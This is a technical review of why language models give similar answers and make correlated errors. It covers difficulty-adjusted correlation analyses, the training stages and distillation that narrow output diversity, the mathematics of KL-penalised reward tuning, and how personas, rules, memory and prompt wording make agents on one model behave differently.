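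The 20% exclusion rate in the hiring simulation need not conflict with the rarity of exclusion, because it depends on how selective the firms are. If each firm interviewed three-quarters of the applicants instead of one quarter, 20 firms with one shared model would exclude only 25%, and firms with different models would exclude fewer. The rate of exclusion therefore depends as much on the number of places as on the similarity of the models.

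### Joint failure from difficulty alone

When some questions are harder than others, models fail together more often and also agree more often overall. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that models err independently of one another on questions of the same type.

| Type of question | Share of questions | Chance that one model errs | Chance that two models both err |
|---|---|---|---|
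| Easy | 80% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 20% | 80% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The two models each err on 20% of the questions, and both err on 13%. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would err on only 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). Ten such models all fail together on about 2% of questions, compared with about one question in ten million if their errors were independent.

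Jo and colleagues examined how much of the agreement in Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data could arise in this way. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their version,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is low for hard questions, and a is how strongly ability affects success on that question. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance on a question with d = 0 and a 16% chance on one with d = −2.

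They then scored each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, subtracted this prediction from the score, and measured whether the remainders of two models were correlated. When both models fail the easier of these two questions, each has a remainder of −0.84, and the product, 0.71, adds a lot to their correlation. When both fail the harder one, each has a remainder of −0.16, and the product, 0.03, adds little.

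Correlations between models were strong on both leaderboards when the analysis adjusted for accuracy but not for difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty as well shrank them sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

In their main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or by avoiding a wrong one. A wrong option that many models choose therefore counts as a difficult item. But the models could be choosing it because they all learned the same misconception from the same web pages. This matters for interpreting the results, because the adjustment for difficulty would count that shared misconception as difficulty too. The results changed little when they treated each whole question as one item, but a shared misconception would also make the whole question look difficult.

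### Difficulty for whom?

The method measures a question's difficulty only by how many models miss it, so the choice of models affects the result.

Suppose ten nearly identical models all miss a question. If the dataset contains no other models, the method rates the question as extremely hard and predicts that all ten will fail. If we add ten unrelated models of similar ability and they all answer correctly, the predicted chance of success rises to about a half. The ten failures are now surprising, so the method detects a correlation between the original models that it had missed.

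Jo and colleagues observed this effect in real data. When they analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, those models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their architecture and training. The correlations appeared as they added models from other developers. They saw the same effect with simpler models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, looked independent until the analysis included other types of model.

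This leaves two explanations for the weak correlations on HELM. The models may have little in common beyond finding the same questions hard, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses look like properties of the questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't show which is right.

The Hugging Face data are more informative because they cover a wider range of models and contributors. When Jo and colleagues allowed each model two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. The clusters matched the models' origins, including their contributors and model families, better than they matched overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

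An August 2026 analysis that has not gone through peer review illustrates how large the adjustment can be. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, used data on 395 models and 27,842 questions. The unadjusted measure was chance-adjusted agreement,

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement depends only on the models' accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy predicts, and 1 means complete agreement. The median score was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between models was −0.018.

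The 0.498 is less striking than it looks, because differences in question difficulty can raise the score by themselves. In the example with easy and hard questions, if there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, two models agree on 77% of questions, compared with an expected 65%, which gives a score of 0.35. Zinner's two medians are also different statistics, so the drop between them doesn't precisely measure how much of the agreement is due to question difficulty. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had enough questions in common to be included.

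### What survives the adjustment

In Zinner's newer data, ten models answered 1,500 fresh questions. After the adjustment for difficulty, models from different families still showed a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093).

Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family make the same mistakes. Zinner grouped models by their failures and found that the groups matched developers no better than chance. In Kim and colleagues' regression, models with the same developer or architecture shared more mistakes. Both results can be right, since an effect of a few percentage points may be too weak for a grouping method to detect. Hard questions alone don't readily explain the regression result, because all pairs faced the same questions and related models still made the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones of similar accuracy. The link between accuracy and shared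 mistakes is less secure, because more accurate pairs err together on a different and probably harder set of questions.

How much of the remaining agreement counts as monoculture depends on which causes of agreement the null model includes. If it includes similar training, on the view that this is a normal feature of language models, the estimate will leave out the agreement that similar training causes. A researcher studying the effects of similar training therefore has to exclude it from the null model. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a null model on theoretical grounds, comparing several reasonable ones, and looking for the cause when their results differ. The argument over similarity thresholds for longer texts was also about a baseline, but nobody has yet settled on a suitable null model for free text.

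People can serve as the baseline instead. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models with human readers at picking out the important sentences in a text. The models agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with the readers. This method avoids estimating difficulty from the models themselves, but the result depends on which readers take part. The task also has no answer key, so the study can't show whether the models or the readers were mistaken.

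The unadjusted numbers are the right ones for some purposes, such as using one agent to check another, where the owner needs to know how often both will be wrong, whatever the reason. In the example with easy and hard questions, the checker would miss 65% of the first agent's errors if it had to find the right answer itself, even though the two models' errors are independent within each type of question. The adjustment matters when the owner considers replacing the checker. If the joint errors come from similar training, a model with different training could catch more of them, but if the questions are hard for every available model, a different model of the same ability won't help much.

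## Where in training does the sameness arise?

Similar training is one possible explanation for why models give the same answers and make the same mistakes, but training has several different stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns from instructions paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems, where software can check the result. At any of these stages, developers may also use text that another model wrote, a practice called distillation.

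To find out what each stage contributes, researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each stage. The companies behind leading closed models don't publish these, so nearly all of the evidence comes from a few open models, mainly the OLMo models and Tülu 3, which builds on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1. The results can be applied to Claude or GPT only by analogy.

### What models share after pretraining

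Developers take much of their pretraining text from the public web, so models from different companies have learned from many of the same pages. Models share answers more often than they would if they were only repeating words in proportion to their frequency in text. Parikh looked up how often each answer given by any model in the census appears in large collections of text. The models gave their most common answer 63% of the time, whereas a program that chose among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in those collections would give it 12% of the time on average.

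The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot" in ordinary text, but only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables were "potato". "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick a word. More frequent words did tend to be given more often in 82 of 95 categories, but the average correlation was only 0.30.

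This test rules out overall word frequency as the main explanation, but not pretraining. A model predicts each word from its context, which Parikh's frequencies ignore, and "oak" may be far more common after "trees such as" than it is in general.

Pretrained models already seem to favour the common answers. Because a pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question, Parikh read its probabilities instead of sampling answers. For each category, he compared the probabilities of about six leading answers from the census. The pretrained models ranked the census's most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance.

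In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) brought out similar preferences in three small pretrained models by changing the prompt. The models completed sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. With that opening, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief 85% and 76% of the time. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common image for nostalgia differed (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

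This comparison changed only the opening, and it shows that a pretrained model can converge without any post-training, but not where the model learned to do so. The web now contains many chatbot answers, and a chatbot-like opening may lead the model to imitate them. If so, some of the sameness in pretrained models comes from the post-training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may converge with less prompting because its pretraining data contained more chatbot answers, but they didn't examine the data.

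### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Parikh asked the checkpoints of three open models the 96 census questions, 20 times each. The table shows the share of answers that matched the most common answer in the census.

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
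| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three models, the largest step towards the common answers came at SFT. Part of that step was learning to answer the question, because the pretrained models often produced something other than a tree or a cheese when asked for one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT also strengthened an existing preference. The model ranked the common answer first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but that answer's share of the probability among the leading candidates rose from 44% to 58%.

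"Serendipity" is an exception. When asked 199 times to pick a word, the pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these contain an invented random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. The examples may have taught the model to pick the word, but the evidence is only a correlation. To test the idea directly, Parikh proposes training the same model with and without them.

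Fortier and colleagues compared the later checkpoints of four OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models on 100 open-ended requests. After SFT, one model's responses to the same request already had an average embedding similarity above 0.7 for most requests, and the later stages raised it only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a similarity of 0.7 isn't by itself evidence of shared ideas. Fortier and colleagues left the pretrained models out of their comparison, so it doesn't show how much SFT raised the similarity.

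Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, looked more closely at what changes during SFT. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on fifteen random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, some playful and some formal, and collected 2,000 valid answers after each opening. The pretrained models' answers depended heavily on the opening. For example, one opening led to a strong preference for 7 and another to a preference for 1. After SFT, the opening had little effect on the answers.

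SFT can also make copies in different contexts agree more often by making their answers depend less on context. Suppose a pretrained model picks the numbers 7, 1 and 4 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after a playful opening, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after a formal one. Two copies with different openings match 29% of the time. If SFT makes both copies use the first set of probabilities, they match 54% of the time, even though neither has become more predictable. The effect has limits, since Vo and colleagues found that finished models still change many answers when the whole scenario changes.

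Samanta and colleagues also report that the distribution after SFT closely resembled the pretrained model's distribution after one of the 100 openings. The later stages then moved more probability onto that distribution's main options. They call this crystallization, after the way a liquid solidifies around a seed crystal. But they found each seed by searching the 100 pretrained distributions for the one closest to the result, which guarantees some resemblance. They found seeds for Tülu 3 in OLMo 2 by the same kind of search. Identifying the seed before fine-tuning would be a much stronger test, which they leave to future work.

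The best causal evidence on SFT comes from an experiment in which Fortier and colleagues controlled the training examples. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics or used the images they expected to see. For four of the five topics, one image was still clearly the most common in the model's output, and it hadn't come from the fine-tuning examples.

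They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the extra metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share was only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt deliberately odd food images, such as "Time is a sandwich", and continued to compare time to a river.

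Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their follow-up suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor after training on five to seven copies of it. Commercial SFT collections can contain millions of examples, and a stock phrase could easily appear in many of them. The experiment does show that one example has little effect when it goes against the model's existing preferences, at least for metaphors in one small model.

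### How rewards can concentrate a model on one answer

Preference tuning starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better answer in each pair. In one common method, a reward model learns to predict these judgments by giving each answer a score, called the reward, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same mathematical goal but trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

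Maximising the average reward gives a model no reason to vary its answers. Suppose it can answer "oak", with a reward of 1.0, or "hornbeam", with a reward of 0.8. If it answers "oak" with probability p, its average reward is

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2p

This is highest when p = 1, so the best strategy is to answer "oak" every time. The same would be true if "hornbeam" had a reward of 0.99.

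Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from a reference, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π(y) is the new probability of answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference probability, then

KL = sum over all answers of π(y) × ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

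To find the best distribution, consider moving a small amount of probability from "hornbeam" to "oak". For each unit moved, the average reward rises by 0.2, and the penalty changes by

β × (ln[π(oak) / π_ref(oak)] − ln[π(hornbeam) / π_ref(hornbeam)])

At the optimum the gain equals the cost, because otherwise moving a little more probability one way or the other would help. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

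π(oak) / π(hornbeam) = [π_ref(oak) / π_ref(hornbeam)] × exp(0.2 / β)

The same reasoning works for any number of answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the general result:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward difference sits inside an exponential and is divided by β, so a small difference can have a large effect when β is small. Suppose the reference model answers "oak" 60% of the time:

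| Penalty strength β | Share of "oak" after tuning | Chance that two copies match |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 98% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. The example fits both descriptions, because "Hornbeam" always keeps some probability, but at β = 0.05 only about 12 copies in a thousand would give it.

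If the two answers had equal rewards, the formula would leave them at 60% and 40%. Unequal quality therefore can't explain convergence on questions where the answers are equally good. One possible explanation is that raters prefer typical text, perhaps because familiar wording is easier to read and sounds right. Suppose they add a bonus to the reward in proportion to how likely the answer already was, α × ln π_ref(y). For answers of equal quality, the optimum is then

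π(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) / Z

This has the same form as lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole answers and is now part of the model. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to the temperature of 0.5 that raised the top answer from 0.8 to 0.97 in the earlier example. The same rise would happen here even though raters never judged the other answers to be wrong or badly written.

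Parikh reports that Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language models acting as judges prefer the most common answers. This supports the explanation in the case of automated raters, but it doesn't show that people have the same preference, or how much of the convergence would disappear if no rater had it.

### Fine-tuning or preference tuning?

Early work tended to attribute the sameness to preference tuning. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "generative monoculture" for cases where a model's output varies less than the human text it probably learned from. They compared human and model reviews of 742 books. The average sentiment of the human reviews ranged from very negative to very positive across books, while the chat version of Llama 2 reviewed nearly all of them positively. GPT-4's correct solutions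 to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's did. Some of this narrowing is useful, since the models' code was more often efficient. Wu and colleagues conjectured that training on human preferences caused the narrowing. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less diverse.

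Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the training stages and also attributed the sameness to preference tuning. Liu sampled several answers to each factual question and measured how often they all fell into a single group of similar answers. For one series of checkpoints, this happened on 0.0% of questions after pretraining, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, the final figure was only 0.5%, so the effect depends on how developers train the model.

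Liu's measure detects only near-total collapse, which may be why it shows the loss happening later than the census does. Suppose a model's top answer has a probability of 0.3 after pretraining, 0.6 after SFT and 0.75 after DPO. That probability rises more at SFT, but the chance that ten samples all give the top answer rises mostly at DPO. It is almost zero after pretraining, 0.6% after SFT and 5.6% after DPO. The choice of measure can't explain everything, however, because Liu also measured the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and it fell more than twice as much at DPO as at SFT.

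*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a better explanation for the disagreement. The paper follows three versions of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same pretrained model. In SFT, "Think" learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and "Instruct" learned from a broader mix of sources. "RL-Zero" skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

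| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up with similar diversity, but they lost diversity at different stages. If the SFT examples are narrow, DPO may have little diversity left to remove. This comparison is better controlled than most because both versions descend from one pretrained model. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from a Think model that had already been through SFT, and Instruct regained some of the diversity that Think had lost.

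RL-Zero shows that training on rewards needn't remove much variety, but it also gained less from training in some areas. Its stories were about as varied as the pretrained model's but won only about half of their comparisons against them, whereas stories from Think and Instruct won more than 97%.

Models lose variety partly because they make fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a set of programming problems, so most of the variety lost on the programming problems consisted of wrong answers.

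### Training on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can narrow the student's range to what the teacher tends to produce, and it can make students of the same teacher resemble each other, even if competing companies train them. Think's large loss of diversity at SFT is consistent with this narrowing, because all of its worked solutions came from two teachers.

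Training on model-written text doesn't always have this result. DeepSeek's V3-0324 was trained partly on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, and it gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 census categories. V3.2's training history also includes model-written reasoning, but it gave the same answer every time in only 7 categories. The two models share a pretrained model but have very different surprisal scores, and their most common answers differ in 40 categories. Later training can therefore change both a model's most common answer and how often the model gives it, but DeepSeek changed too many things at once to tell which change was responsible.

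For agents, distillation may affect actions as well as words. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models from eight providers used software tools. They tried to measure only optional habits, because agents that complete the same task must take some of the same steps. An agent that changes a flight booking has to find the booking, for instance, but it may not have to check it again afterwards. Models from the same family were 5.9 percentage points more similar in their tool use than models from different families. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did.

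Yang and colleagues also distilled a model themselves and found that their measure could distinguish becoming more like the teacher from becoming better at the task. This controlled experiment supports the measure, but the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's outputs is still an inference from similarity.

Some newer models also seem to write like another developer's models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked other models to name the developer behind each text. The three best detectors correctly identified about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But they attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

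A detector that doesn't recognise a new model may name a famous one instead, so Desai and colleagues checked the reasons the detectors gave. For most open models mistaken for Claude, the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, they cited Claude's dry wit, and some also cited its habit of putting spaces around dashes. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. The pattern also fits public reports of distillation, including Elon Musk's testimony that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. All of this evidence is correlational, since outsiders can't retrain Kimi K3 without the suspected data.

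### How models can share answers but not a style

Models can converge on the same answers and still differ enough in style for a detector to tell their developers apart from one text. Two models can both compare time to a river but differ in punctuation, sentence length and choice of minor words, and these small differences add up over a long text. Suppose one model shows each of 25 independent habits in 60% of its texts and another shows each in 40%. On any one habit, texts from the two models match 48% of the time, barely less than the 52% for two texts from the same model. A detector that relies on one habit is right 60% of the time, but one that goes by the majority of all 25 is right about 85% of the time.

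*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) measured how robust such fingerprints are. Its classifier identified which of eight models wrote a response with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by chance. It reached 80% using only vocabulary and spelling, and 52% using only length, layout and punctuation. Accuracy was still 56% after the researchers had a language model paraphrase every response, then removed words from the beginning and end and stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation.

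Fingerprints also persist after distillation. In three teacher-student pairs, the classifier distinguished teacher from student with 75%, 78% and 99.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A student can therefore take on much of its teacher's behaviour and still be identifiable. So a detector's correct identification of the model that wrote a text is weak evidence about whether another model would have made the same point.

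## What makes agents on one model behave differently?

Copies of a model have the same prior, but they draw answers from the same distribution only if they also receive the same input. Owners can change the input by editing the persona file, the operating rules or the wording of a request. They can also raise the temperature or switch to another model, and developers can train a model to vary its answers.

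Differences between agents can be lasting or can change from one answer to the next. Suppose two agents name a cheese every day. If one always names cheddar and the other always gouda, they never match. If each picks between the two at random, they match half the time. Either way, the overall record is half cheddar and half gouda. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that contain the same species, one where every plot has all the species and one where each plot has only one. A persona file can make an agent consistently different from other copies, while a higher temperature only makes each agent's own answers more varied.

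### Persona files

Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran their thirteen agents on Moltbook for one week. The software started a session for each agent about every 20 minutes, or roughly 400 times in all. In every session, the agents had the same instructions: look through the 25 newest posts, find three that interested them, comment, and write a post if they had something to say. The control agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default persona and operating rules. Each of the other twelve differed from the control in its persona, rules or model.

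| Agent | Change from the control | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona: cryptic, rarely speaks | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona: warm and thorough | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona: challenges consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
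| Mirror | Persona: adopts others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Maverick | Rules: acts freely, keeps memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: acts freely, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, keeps memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Opus | Model: Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet | Model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
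| Qwen | Model: Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| GPT | Model: GPT 5.4 | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |

Average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across personas, compared with 92 to 216 across models. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file has the strongest effect on how an agent behaves.

Some of the persona files contain direct instructions about the behavior the study measured. Oracle's instructions were to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never ask questions, and it wrote nine words at a time and asked none. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash can follow style instructions for a week on a busy forum, even though everything else the agents read could have made the instructions less effective. But how much the agents differed depends on how extreme their personas were. Four milder personas might have differed less than the four models did.

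Each condition had only one agent, and nobody ran a second control to see how much two identical agents would differ. Chance is unlikely to explain Oracle's nine words, but it could easily explain the gap between Mirror's 84 and the control's 92.

The measures also capture little of the content. Three of the four in the table count words, question marks and stock phrases, and the phrases of disagreement include ordinary words such as "but" and "however". The fourth, the number of communities an agent visited, is a rough guide to its range of topics. None of the four shows whether Oracle and Explainer would have made different points about the same post.

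Some evidence suggests that personas can change content if someone selects them for that purpose. *Persona Generators* (2026) used an automated search to find sets of widely varying personas. With standard prompts, a model's jokes clustered around a few themes, including skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership. The paper reports less clustering with the personas from the search. But part of the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, and the example of the river and the weaver showed how such a plot can mislead.

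### Operating rules and memory

Operating rules affected length less than personas did. The four agents with new rules averaged between 66 and 93 words. Maverick, which could act freely and keep its memory, asked more than three times as many questions as the other three.

The results for memory are inconsistent. The cautious agent without memory, Ghost, visited 11 communities, while the cautious agent with memory visited 4. The free agent without memory, Drifter, visited 5, while the free agent with memory visited 8. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost ranged widely because it couldn't form habits without memory, but then Drifter should have ranged widely too. With one agent in each condition, chance is at least as good an explanation.

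The agents without memory may also have had access to more of their history than the design intended. Their rules prohibited reading or writing memory files, but OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent, so earlier activity could have remained in the model's input.

In principle, memory could make identical agents behave increasingly differently. If two of them read different posts on their first day and take notes, they start the second day with different inputs, and each later note can add to the difference. The experiment couldn't test this because it didn't compare identical agents with memory over time.

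The groups also differed in the message that started each session. It told the control and persona agents to follow their personality, the rules agents to follow their rules, and the model agents only to engage with the platform. All four rules agents disagreed less than the control, and all four model agents disagreed more and asked fewer questions. The starting message could have contributed to any of these differences.

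### Do posts match declared personas?

A much larger study, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), seems to find that personas hardly matter. It covers a month of activity by about 148,000 Moltbook agents, starting in late January 2026. About 33,000 of them had a public profile of at least 50 characters, which the researchers treated as the agent's declared persona. They used embeddings to measure how similar these agents' posts and comments were to their profiles.

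For comparison, they also paired profiles with the writing of randomly chosen agents. Of these random pairs, 5% had a similarity above 0.698, compared with 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments paired with their own agent's profile. If unrelated texts pass this threshold 5% of the time and related ones always pass, only about 1% of posts and 6% of comments relate to the profile. The true shares are higher if some related texts miss the threshold.

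The match also weakened with time. Among agents active for at least seven days, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. The random pairs had a median of 0.491, so the match was weak from the start.

Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts were less similar to the agent's profile, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers interpret this as drift in response to rewards. But similarity was falling over time anyway, so later posts would probably have scored lower even without the upvotes.

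Token trading may have added to the fall. About 57% of posts in the dataset contained machine-readable commands for a token system, and well over half of those appeared on 9 February. Unless the analysis excluded these posts, an agent that started posting these commands would seem to have abandoned its persona.

The two studies may be compatible, because they measured different things. Feng and colleagues used the public profile, which may reveal little about the private persona file that the model receives. They also measured similarity of meaning, while Wilson and colleagues mostly measured style. Oracle could write nine cryptic words about databases and follow its persona file completely, but if that post were compared with a profile describing a calm observer, their embeddings would have little similarity.

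The agents' circumstances differed too. Wilson and colleagues wrote vivid personas and reminded the agents of them in every session, which ordinary owners may not do. They also reported only averages for the whole week, so their results can't show whether the personas' influence weakened over that time.

Both sets of results would make sense if personas affect how agents write more than what they write about. Researchers could test this by tracking style and subject over several weeks for agents whose persona files they know, with several agents for each persona.

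### The wording of the request

Jiang and colleagues, who described the "artificial hivemind", tested min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one. Its developers had claimed that it increases variety, but most responses remained very similar. Jiang and colleagues therefore concluded that preserving variety would require changes to training.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method isn't evidence that others would fail, and that Jiang and colleagues didn't show that any change to training would work better. They also dispute that min-p sampling increases variety at all. When they reanalysed the human ratings its developers had collected, they found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling.

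They then tested whether rewording the request would help. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives, with 50 responses to each. One alternative only added the word "creative". Another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

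One of their measures, effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of embeddings varies in. It is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and rises as the variation spreads more evenly over more directions. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17 to 29 for the average model and from 44 to 120 for all the models together. The poet prompt also made responses about a quarter shorter, so longer answers can't explain the increase.

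The prompts mainly broadened each model's own range of responses, and moved the typical responses of different models apart much less. On a measure based on average distance, four of the five alternatives brought those typical responses slightly closer together, although effective rank showed a modest spread.

Responses can have more varied embeddings without containing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model sort the responses to the plain request and two of the alternatives by their main idea. Among the responses it could classify, the most common idea appeared in 48% of those to the plain request and about 34% of those to the alternatives. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The share of responses that didn't fit any common idea also rose, from 20% to around 40%. Those responses may contain many rare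 ideas or just unusual versions of familiar ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that only retraining can increase measured variety. It doesn't show that the more varied metaphors are as good, a question Schaeffer and colleagues leave open. Jiang and colleagues also wanted a solution that needs no effort from users. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that providers could add the wording themselves. All copies of the model would still share one distribution of answers, though a wider one.

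### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A verbalized sampling prompt asks a model for several answers at once and a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking for five responses and telling the model to sample them at random from its full distribution. A variant of the prompt asks only for responses with probabilities below 0.10.

The method builds on the idea that raters score text higher for being typical, which makes preference tuning concentrate a model on its most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Human raters tended to find a response more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. People therefore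 seem to share the preference for typical text that other researchers found in automated raters. However, the more likely responses may also have been clearer, and correctness ratings wouldn't capture that.

If tuning has concentrated a model on one typical joke, a request for a joke will usually produce that joke, but the typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a list with some variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a list can approximate the distribution the model learned in pretraining. In their test, direct requests for names of American states mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

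In tests of creative writing, responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with verbalized sampling as with direct requests, and human ratings were about 26% higher. Verbalized sampling recovered about 67% of the pretrained model's variety. More capable models benefited more.

For copies of the same model, the benefit depends on how each agent chooses from its list. Suppose every copy lists the same five jokes with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If each agent posts the most likely joke, they all post the same one. If software instead draws a joke for each agent according to the probabilities, any two agents post the same joke only 22.5% of the time.

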